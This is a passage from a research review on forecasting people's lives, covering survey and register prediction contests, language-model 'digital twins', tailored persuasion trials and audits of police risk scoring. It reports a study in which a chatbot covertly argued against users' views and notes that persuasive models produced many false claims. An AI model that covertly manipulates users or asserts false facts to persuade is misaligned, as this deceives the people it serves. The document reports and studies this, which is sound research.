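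The results so far come from half of the sample, 2,121 families, and the researchers have kept the other half for a final check. They used standard methods rather than the newest ones, and they suggest that models trained in advance on many other tables of data might do better. They also predicted six years ahead, while forecasts by American social services often cover only weeks or months. But all of the families were in the same survey at the same time, so the scores do not show how well the models would work if patterns changed between an agency's past cases and its new ones. The same is true of the tests of trait inference and the Danish and Dutch studies.

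### Which outcomes are predictable

The most predictable outcomes in the American survey were those that change slowly or that surveyors had measured before. They included whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent (R² of 0.63), the teenager's body mass index (0.59) and skin colour (0.58), and household income (0.53). Outcomes about a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those about the teenager. Parents' lives may be more settled. The surveys had also asked parents many of the same questions in earlier years, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because parents were more predictable even on questions first asked when the child was 15.

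Events are easier to forecast when they have already begun. In the Dutch registers, the best model identified a larger share of births in early 2021 than of later births, and the share fell fastest in the first few months. Many of the earliest babies had been conceived before the data ended. Similarly, life2vec identified a smaller share of deaths the further they were from the end of its data. Savcisens and colleagues looked up the causes of five deaths among people whom the model had rated at very low risk of dying. Two were accidents, two were cancers and one was a heart attack, and the earlier records probably showed no signs of any of them.

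Health is therefore a more promising field for forecasting than grades or evictions, since many diseases develop over years and leave a trail of diagnoses. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 people in UK Biobank, a British research project, and then tested without adjustment on 1.9 million Danes. The model estimated people's rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models designed for a single disease. This is a much better result than the American survey produced, and it held up in another country. But like the medical models it was compared with, it gives only a person's risk of falling ill. Doctors can still use such estimates to offer an extra scan to everyone at high risk, even if most of those people never fall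 ill.

Low accuracy in forecasting life events is harder to excuse when a forecast leads to a penalty. Lundberg and colleagues found that part of the error comes from events that happen after the data end. Child-protection agencies and schools that use such scores should at least check whether a complex model predicts their own cases better than a simple one, as Cantrell and colleagues recommend.

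### What companies might know

Cantrell and colleagues distinguish three main sources of data that follow individuals over time: surveys, government records and the digital traces that companies hold. The studies of grades, births, deaths and the 484 outcomes used only the first two, so they cannot establish how well a phone company, search engine or bank could forecast a customer's life.

Company data could give better predictions because they are more recent, often arriving every minute, whereas the Challenge data stopped six years before the outcomes. They may also show what people want. Dutch researchers had to ask people whether they hoped for a child, but a search engine might infer it from searches about fertility, and a shop from purchases. Stated intentions were the most useful information in PreFer, so even an imperfect substitute could improve predictions more than decades of tax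 records.

The quantity of company data is a weaker reason to expect companies to predict better. Adding the last few million people to the Dutch register model barely improved its predictions, and among the Danish students, phone data did not significantly improve predictions based on school grades and family background. A company's advantage would have to come from having different kinds of information about people. It would vary by outcome, because a bank sees missed payments before a default but may know nothing about a customer's health.

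The Social Complexity Lab argues that the public cannot judge companies' forecasts because they are made in private. Companies could adapt the contest format to test these forecasts by letting outside teams work on their data in a secure system while an independent body kept the outcomes hidden, as Statistics Netherlands did for births. Such a contest would also need a simple baseline, such as the customer's past behaviour.

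## Language models that simulate a particular person

Surveying customers is slow and expensive. Researchers and start-ups now offer a substitute called a digital twin, a language model meant to answer questions as one particular person would. Usually, a researcher puts a person's interview, past answers or digital traces into the model's prompt, tells it to imitate that person, and asks a new question. Some researchers instead train the model further on such records, as one team did in the Dutch births contest. To test a twin, researchers ask the real person the same question and compare the answers.

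### A thousand interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also completed a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. The researchers gave each person's transcript to GPT-4o and asked it to predict that person's answers.

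The model chose the same survey answer as the person 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. People are not perfectly consistent either. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their answers. The researchers divided the first figure by the second to get a normalised accuracy:

68.85% / 81.25% = 0.85

Although this score is 85%, the model got almost a third of the answers wrong. The score can also exceed 100%. If a woman randomly gives answer A to a question 90% of the time and answer B the rest, two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always predicts A will be right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 110% (0.9 / 0.82).

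A model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. They also tested a version that had the person's other survey answers as well as the interview:

| Test | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | The person, two weeks later |
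|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions: share of answers matched | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| Personality: average error on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games: average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The extra data clearly helped predict attitudes and personality, partly because people had already revealed some of the answers in their interviews. They had stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and given a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The extra data did not help predict choices in the games, where no twin did better than a rule that predicts the average choice for everyone.

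Three of the researchers, including Park, co-founded Simile, a company that sells such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before founding Simile, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Accuracy and telling people apart

Larger tests use *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and compared its predictions with the person's new answers.

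The researchers divided the average gap between the twin's answers and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1 to get accuracy. If a person answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, which is 6 points long, and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who give higher answers tend to have twins that do too.

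| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Even random answers score 0.63 on accuracy, because a guess on a short scale is rarely far off. Adding the 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It also raised the correlation to 0.20, but that accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. If predicted and actual answers are jointly normally distributed, a twin built from the 500 answers puts about 56% of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 55% for a twin built from demographics.

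Predictions can correlate better with people's real answers without getting any closer to them. Suppose two people of the same age, sex and income rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins built from demographics answer 3 for both, so each is off by one. Twins built from all the data might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one but in the right order. The order is enough for an advertiser looking for the keenest customers, but a doctor who wants to know how one patient feels needs an accurate rating.

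The 2024 interview study reported much higher correlations, such as 0.78 for personality, but Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across the questions each person answered. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than anxious, so a model that gives everyone the same typical profile can correlate well with nearly all of them without distinguishing between them. This would explain why, in the 2026 revision, the demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73 for personality although their average error was no smaller than the error from guessing the average.

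The two studies also differ on whether rich data help, probably because they asked different kinds of questions. The General Social Survey covers much the same ground as a life-story interview, whereas the 19 new studies often asked about things the earlier answers did not cover. A better model is unlikely to be the main reason, since interviews already helped GPT-4o in 2024, while Peng and colleagues tried newer models and never got a correlation above 0.23. Wang and Siu (2026) found a similar problem with interviews in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*. They interviewed office workers about their work and had the workers' digital twins rate ideas for new AI products. The twins' ratings had about the right spread overall but did not match the individual workers' ratings.

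Averages across many twins were not very accurate either. They differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as imprecise as surveying ten real people. The twins' answers varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

Someone who needs only group averages may not need personal data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model built without interviews or individual records. About 4.5% of the model's answers would have to change to match a group's real answers to questions left out of training, compared with 5.6% when the national figure is used for every group.

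### Centaur

Psychologists have tried to build a general model of human choices by training on experiments rather than interviews. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3.1. They trained it further on over 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments, according to the version published in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments, a result its critics acknowledge in *Centaur: A model without a theory*.

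Centaur predicts a participant's next choice in an experiment from the choices they have made so far. An error on one choice does not carry over to the next, because the model is then given the person's actual choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested the model on three tasks, including when it had to make all the choices itself. When it did, its behaviour differed systematically from that of people. Good prediction of the next choice is therefore weak evidence that Centaur could simulate a person through a whole experiment.

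*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and would fit any data with regular patterns, whether or not they came from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes that matching people's behaviour shows that a model works like the mind. These objections matter less if the goal is only prediction, but a model without the right mechanism may fail when circumstances change.

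Others see Centaur as a useful stand-in for participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) argues that its simulated choices are often hard to distinguish from human ones, and that researchers can ask for a specific profile, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from Centaur's choices in 50 simulated experiments. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with people and report that such theories can generalise to humans. But developing a theory of how people choose in general is much easier than simulating one person. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build their twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1, possibly because it is based on an older model.

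### What the sellers claim

Simile's *The Simulation Company* says the company is developing a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale", and that customers already use its simulations to rehearse earnings calls and model the outcomes of lawsuits. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $2 billion, and that it claims 85–99% accuracy and aims to model all eight billion people on earth.

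None of the independent tests supports a claim about "any situation". The lower figure of 85% matches the normalised accuracy from 2024, when 69% of answers were right on a survey whose topics overlapped with the interviews.

Simile's best-documented customer is CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health insurance company. CX Network's *How CVS Health created an always on customer using agentic twins* describes it as an investor in Simile. CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management* calls its twins "faithful proxies for real people" and reports that they agreed with known findings up to 95% of the time in internal tests. That figure is the best result rather than the typical one, and matching a known finding about customers in general does not show that any one twin resembles the person it simulates.

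CVS Health's twins draw on 2.9 million responses from over 400,000 participants, or about seven each. The company can add customer records and support calls, but Peng and colleagues had more than 500 answers per person and barely improved on predictions from demographics. CVS Health is more cautious in using the twins than in describing them, since it still relies on studies of real people for high-stakes decisions.

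Companies also want to know whether a change in price or wording would alter behaviour. In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues ran their twins through five social science experiments, and even the twins with the most data exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. The twins mostly ranked the effects correctly, so a simulation may help a company choose which of several ideas to test on real customers.

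The polling company Gallup is also testing Simile's method, using interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, report early results for the general population that were close enough to justify further work. Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published population estimates.

### The number of possible situations

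In *Predicting human behaviour*, a newsletter essay based on a talk by the researcher Dokyun Lee, Stafford doubts that more data can solve the problem. He describes prediction as linking situations to outcomes. A model trained on what happened in situations X₁, X₂ and X₃ can repeat those outcomes and make a reasonable guess about a situation between them. But people usually want predictions about a new situation, X₄, for which there are no data to train or check the model. Stafford concludes that simulated people will be useless exactly when accurate predictions would be most valuable.

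If just 20 yes-or-no details affect a choice, such as whether the person is in a hurry or a friend is watching, there are more than a million (2²⁰) possible situations, and nobody's records cover more than a tiny fraction of them. People also change with experience. In addition, small changes in the wording of a question can reverse a model's answer. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, found severe sensitivity to wording when they asked 18 models to predict individuals' opinions on policy.

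Stafford's conclusion is too strong, because new situations usually resemble old ones in some ways, and researchers can test predictions about them afterwards. Peng and colleagues tested such predictions and found a positive correlation for 157 of their 164 outcomes, though it was usually weak. The evidence does support a more modest version of his argument, that accuracy falls as questions become less familiar. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns for the survey company Verasight, reports that the company's twins came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result.

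Some apparent successes may also come from the model reproducing memorized results. People tend to stick with an option already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, which was probably described in the model's training data, but none in a newly designed one.

### From answers to conduct

Most of these tests compare a twin's answers with a person's answers, so they show how well the twin predicts what someone will say. A survey answer is good evidence of conduct when people know what they want, are willing to say it and largely control what happens. This is why stated intentions were the best predictor in the Dutch births contest. Answers are less reliable when one option sounds more respectable than the others, and the twins make this problem worse. Their answers correlated less with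 people's answers on such questions, and they reported less use of Netflix and TikTok than the people did.

Using a twin's answers to predict behaviour adds a second source of error. Suppose the twin's answers correlate with the person's at 0.2, and the person's answers correlate with what she does at 0.5. If the twin's answers contain no information about her behaviour beyond what her own answers contain, they correlate with her behaviour at only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

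Of the tests in these studies, the economic games come closest to measuring conduct, because participants' choices affected their pay. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Among other remedies, they propose adding records of observed behaviour, and they cite research in which a model given a log of someone's everyday computer use accurately predicted that person's later behaviour.

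Such a log would be far more intrusive than an interview, because people can choose what to reveal in an interview. Park and colleagues' participants consented only to academic use of their data, and for 25 years after the study they can ask to have it removed.

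## Trials of persuasion tailored to a person's profile

Knowing a person's traits gives a company or campaign power over her only if it can use that knowledge to change what she does. Researchers test this by tailoring messages to people's profiles and measuring whether those messages change more minds or sell more goods. The most useful comparison is with the best message the sender could write without personal data, because if that message works equally well, even an accurate profile doesn't make the sender more persuasive.

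### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known trials. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, but it did let them target people by their Likes. From a database of users' Likes and personality tests, the researchers picked ten Likes typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and ten typical of introverts, such as "Stargate". They then targeted each person based on a single Like.

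In the first trial, a British beauty retailer advertised to women. The researchers wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences.

| Advertisement | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 women | Advertising cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for her presumed personality | 1,576,505 | 238 | 15.1 | £8.10 |
| Written for the opposite personality | 1,553,488 | 152 | 9.8 | £12.70 |

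Matching raised the purchase rate by 54%, the basis for the paper's headline claim of "up to 50% more purchases". It added about five purchases per 100,000 women. A retailer reaching 10 million women could expect about 530 more sales for the same money.

Both trials compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, and neither included an ordinary advertisement for comparison. The second trial advertised a crossword app to 84,176 people. Matching the advertisement to a person's openness led to 31% more installations than mismatching it, but nearly all of the gain came from people low in openness.

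Only the third trial included an ordinary advertisement. A company promoted a puzzle game to 534,250 people who liked similar games, an audience the researchers estimated to be rather introverted. They tested the company's usual text, which advertised "intense action", against one written for introverts, "Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The new text produced 15% more installations. Some of that gain may have come because the new text would have appealed to anyone, though Matz and colleagues report evidence that this does not explain all of it.

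### Who saw which advertisement

Three marketing researchers, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, objected that these were not true experiments. A randomised experiment assigns messages by chance, so the groups are otherwise alike. Facebook instead uses an algorithm to show each advertisement to the people it predicts are most likely to respond.

An invented example shows how this could produce the retailer's result without any persuasion. Suppose keen buyers of cosmetics purchase at a rate of 30 per 100,000 and everyone else at 5 per 100,000, whichever advertisement they see. If the algorithm shows the matched advertisements to an audience that is 40% keen buyers, the purchase rate is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15 per 100,000. If the audience for the mismatched ones is only 20% keen buyers, the rate is 10 per 100,000, and both rates are almost exactly those in the trial.

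In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but argued that they were highly unlikely to explain this pattern. The purchase result held after they adjusted for age, which gives their argument some support. So does the first trial, where matched advertisements drew no more clicks, though a keener audience would probably have clicked more. But an algorithm can select people who are likely to buy without raising clicks, and it can use far more information than age.

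Later tools have not solved the problem. Braun and Schwartz's *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2021) explains that platforms show each advertisement to a different, optimised mix of users even during the tests they offer advertisers. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) advises advertisers to keep using such tests to find which advertisement will do best on the same platform, but not to treat the difference in results as the effect of the wording. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone asking whether a personality profile helps to change people's behaviour, though it matters little to a retailer that only wants more sales.

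### Cambridge Analytica

A few months after Matz and colleagues published their trials, a scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had tried something similar with voters. It belonged to the British company SCL. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, paid Facebook users to take a personality test through an app, which about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the app gathered the profiles and Likes of people who had never heard of it. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, most of them Americans.

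Kogan's company used the test answers to learn which Likes went with which traits, much as Kosinski and colleagues had done, and then estimated the friends' personalities. It broke Facebook's rules by passing the results to Cambridge Analytica, which worked on the 2016 presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump. Cambridge Analytica claimed in its marketing to have 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, and its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed a share of the credit for Trump's victory. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's online advertising, said he had not used the personality profiles and did not think they worked.

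Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, enforced data protection law. Her staff seized the firm's computers, and she reported to Parliament in October 2020. She found that the firm mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that the claim about 5,000 pieces of data was probably exaggerated. The models had some success with people whose data the firm had used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's staff also doubted the methods in internal messages. Denham found no sign that the firm had worked on Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union, beyond some early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party.

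Her investigation examined how data was handled, not whether the firm's advertisements changed any votes, and no published trial has measured that. The case shows how easily a company could obtain millions of people's data without their knowledge. It is weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of tailored persuasion, because the effect of advertising based on inaccurate profiles is a poor guide to what accurate profiles could achieve.

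### Messages written by language models

In 2016 a campaign needed people to write each version of a message. A language model can now write a different version for every voter, and researchers can have it write a generic version to compare with the tailored ones.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested tailored messages on more than 8,000 people. Participants gave facts about themselves, such as their age and political party, and GPT-4 wrote each of them a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some messages used up to nine of the participant's attributes, some used incorrect attributes, and some used none.

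On average, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points compared with a control group, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The gap between the generic and the correctly tailored messages could be due to chance. Each further attribute that GPT-4 used added 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance.

Conversation gives a persuader more opportunity to use personal information. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in a debate between two people. This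 means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these facts was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81). The same facts did not make human debaters more persuasive.

The trial does not establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 with the data had a significant advantage over GPT-4 without them, but Salvi and colleagues explained in their *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. The corrected gain in the odds is 49%, with a margin of error from −3% to +128%. By the same conversion, tailored GPT-4 would beat the untailored version about 60% of the time, but anything from 49% to 69% is compatible with the results.

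A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), narrowed the range. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The study tested three ways of using personal data. The first put the participant's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, into the model's instructions. The second trained a model on this information and nine demographic and political facts, and the third used the same data to select the model's most persuasive replies.

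Personal data added an average of 0.43 points, and no method of using it added more than one point. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive, about five times the gain from personal data. But models that used more facts also made more false claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate.

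In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), American participants read six short appeals from cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by people, and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The tailored appeals were matched to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Extra effect of personal data |
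|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Over 8,000 | Opinion after reading a message | −1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Opinion after a debate | +49% in the odds (could be chance) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Opinion after a conversation | +0.43 points |
| Caffier and colleagues, first trial | 658 | Share of bonus given | No significant gain |
| Caffier and colleagues, second trial | 642 | Share of bonus given | +2.6 points (13.7% against 11.1%) |

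The gain in the second charity trial was about a quarter of a cent per appeal. Because the six charities competed for the same ten cents, some of that gain may be money that would otherwise have gone to another charity.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A model may not need a profile in advance, since it can ask people about themselves during a conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), opinions shifted more in conversations where the model had asked the participant personal questions. This may be partly because people who are open to persuasion are also more willing to talk about themselves.

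### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailored messages with. On support for NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found that a generic message moved opinion by 8.4 points, correctly tailored messages by 5.6 and wrongly tailored ones by only 1.0. If they had compared only the two kinds of tailored message, tailoring would have seemed to make a message almost six times as persuasive. In the first trial by Caffier and colleagues, tailored appeals also beat wrongly tailored ones but not generic ones. The 54% gain for the beauty retailer could therefore come largely from the harm done by mismatched messages.

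Tailoring also looks more effective when the outcome is a rating. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four British studies, with 440 to 804 participants each, in which people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when these matched their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a follow-up with similar advertisements, found that people still rated the matched ones higher after a warning. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for an iPhone after seeing an advertisement written for extraverts. Participants did not have to act on their ratings or pay the price they stated. The first paper cites a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated with attitudes and intentions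 at 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation.

Small trials give unreliable results when the true effect is small. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of their GPT-4 conditions, too few to distinguish a large benefit from tailoring from no benefit. The study with 76,977 people was large enough to detect a benefit of less than half a point.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest other reasons why tailoring may have failed. The strongest argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone, and GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe. Models also tend to reduce a group to its most common view, so a message written for "a Democrat" may seem stereotyped to many Democrats. Tailoring may still work in some cases, and they cite an earlier study that found an advantage on some issues but not others. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they expect future experiments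 to find benefits from using personal data.

In most of these trials, participants described themselves. A real campaign would often have to infer people's traits, and some people would get the wrong message. If a charity in the second donation trial had profiled only 70% of people correctly, it would have received 0.7 × 13.7 + 0.3 × 11.0 = 12.9% of the bonus, and its gain over the generic appeal would have fallen from 2.6 points to 1.8.

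However, the trials gave the models only a few facts about each person, whereas a platform may hold years of messages, purchases and searches. None of these studies tested whether such a record would make a message more persuasive. The evidence is therefore strongest against the idea that knowing a person's demographics makes a persuader much more effective.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to read or discuss a message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used AI could give it a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot. After four weeks, the researchers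 randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different versions of the chatbot.

One version secretly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers told it to do so only where the subject fitted naturally, such as in conversations about jobs or personal finances. After five weeks, only a third of these users had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page of every version, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the trial.

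Over eight weeks, the secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an ordinary chatbot throughout, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, which moved opinion by 0.49 points. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum, the secret persuasion won over about 1 voter in 100, a result that could be chance, and the open conversation won over about 21 in 100.

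The study shows that knowing a user's opinions, habits and preferences helps a persuader little if the subject seldom comes up, though it did not measure the value of personal data. Advertisers have less of a problem because they can pay to put a message in front of someone. But advertisements are brief, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

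### What a small effect is worth

Suppose a campaign persuades one million voters to have a conversation like those in the British study and, generously, that each point of movement in average agreement makes one voter in a hundred switch sides. The conversations would win about 94,000 votes, 4,300 of them due to personal data. In a follow-up a month later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the effect remained, which would leave about 1,700 switched votes due to personal data. Since each switch changes the margin by two, those votes would shift it by 3,400, more than the 537 votes by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000.

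An effect too small to notice in any one person can therefore decide a close election. But a campaign would have difficulty exploiting it, because a million nine-minute conversations take 150,000 hours of voters' time, few elections are that close, and opponents could use the same tools. Winning the other 90,000 or so votes would require no personal data, so a rule against tailored messages would leave most of such a system's power intact.

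Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to contact than for tailoring what they are told. In the British study, the average conversation moved people who had initially disagreed with the statement by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for everyone. On the same generous assumption, 100,000 conversations with opponents would win 15,200 votes, 5,800 more than conversations with people chosen at random. Tailoring the messages would add only about 430 votes. To choose its audience this way, a campaign needs only a rough idea of what each person already thinks, which language models can often infer from their posts. Legal bans on targeting people by sensitive traits, such as political opinions, could therefore limit persuasion more by restricting who receives a message than by restricting what it says.

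## Audits of prediction systems run by police and public agencies

When a police force or benefits office misjudges someone, it can arrest her or stop her income, which is far more serious than a campaign wasting a message on a voter it misjudged. Inspectors, courts, journalists and outside researchers have examined several prediction systems used by public agencies, but they could rarely test accuracy well because the agencies kept their models secret, replaced them before anyone could evaluate them, or left no record of what officials did with the results.

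### Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

In March 2013, Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people they considered at high risk of dying by homicide. The list came from a model that the Illinois Institute of Technology had built from arrest records. The model counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, and how often with someone arrested alongside such a victim, giving more weight to recent arrests. Police officials then changed some of the names by hand.

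Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for RAND, an American research organisation. Chicago had 405 homicides in the following year:

| Group | Homicide victims | Share of the group killed |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 3 | 0.7% |
| Linked to an earlier victim but not on the list | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrested before, with no such link | 253 | 0.03% |
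| No criminal record | 85 | 0.003% |

People on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as residents without a criminal record, but only three of the 426 were killed that year, so a programme that protected everyone on the list could have saved at most three lives. Most victims came from much larger groups whose members each faced a small risk.

The pilot had no measurable effect on who was killed or shot. Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. The latter had been left off partly because each district had its own quota of names. Those on the list were just as likely to become victims, but 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Commanders had received almost no guidance, and most told officers to make contact with the people named. The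 police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. This is an example of function creep, the use of a tool for a purpose other than its original one, because the list was meant to identify likely victims.

In its reply, the Chicago Police Department (2016) objected that RAND had not tested the model's predictions and had studied its first version when the police were already using the fifth. The model's developers said that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. Nobody independent checked that figure, and according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five.

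The inspectors found that the list had grown to 399,412 people by July 2018, because the police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years. A person arrested for a minor traffic offence could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests could not. The scores counted arrests even when they ended in acquittal or dropped charges. The scores were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019, so they did not reflect anything that happened in between.

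Every officer could look up the scores, and from 2015 some arrest reports included them. The county sheriff also had access, and prosecutors sometimes received them. One commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed this for 16%. People the police visited because of their scores could face harsher charges if arrested again, even if they had no convictions. The police ended the programme in November 2019, after spending $3.8 million in federal grants.

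In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. They predicted victimization rather than arrests for shootings because arrests depend partly on whom the police choose to pursue. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17% were shot, 106 times the rate for the whole city. The average predicted risk for each demographic group was also close to the group's actual rate.

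Even so, about five in six of those people were not shot, and the 500 included only about 2% of the city's 4,244 shooting victims in that period. Heller and colleagues argue for offering such people social services instead of police attention. A service that halved their risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person. The scores would be a poor basis for surveillance, since most of the people under suspicion would have done nothing and many would be future victims.

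### Predicted crimes in Plainfield

PredPol, police software later renamed Geolitica, used past crime reports to predict where and when certain crimes would happen. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Each prediction named a type of crime, a police shift of just over 11 hours and a box about 500 feet square. Fewer than 100 predictions, under 0.5%, matched a reported crime.

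The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes a method that favoured the company by using boxes 600 feet square. The journalists left out the 129 predictions where a patrol had visited the box, because the officers might have deterred a crime. Including them made little difference.

| Type of crime | Predictions | Share that matched a crime | Reported crimes predicted |
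|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 20 of 139 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 8 of 116 |

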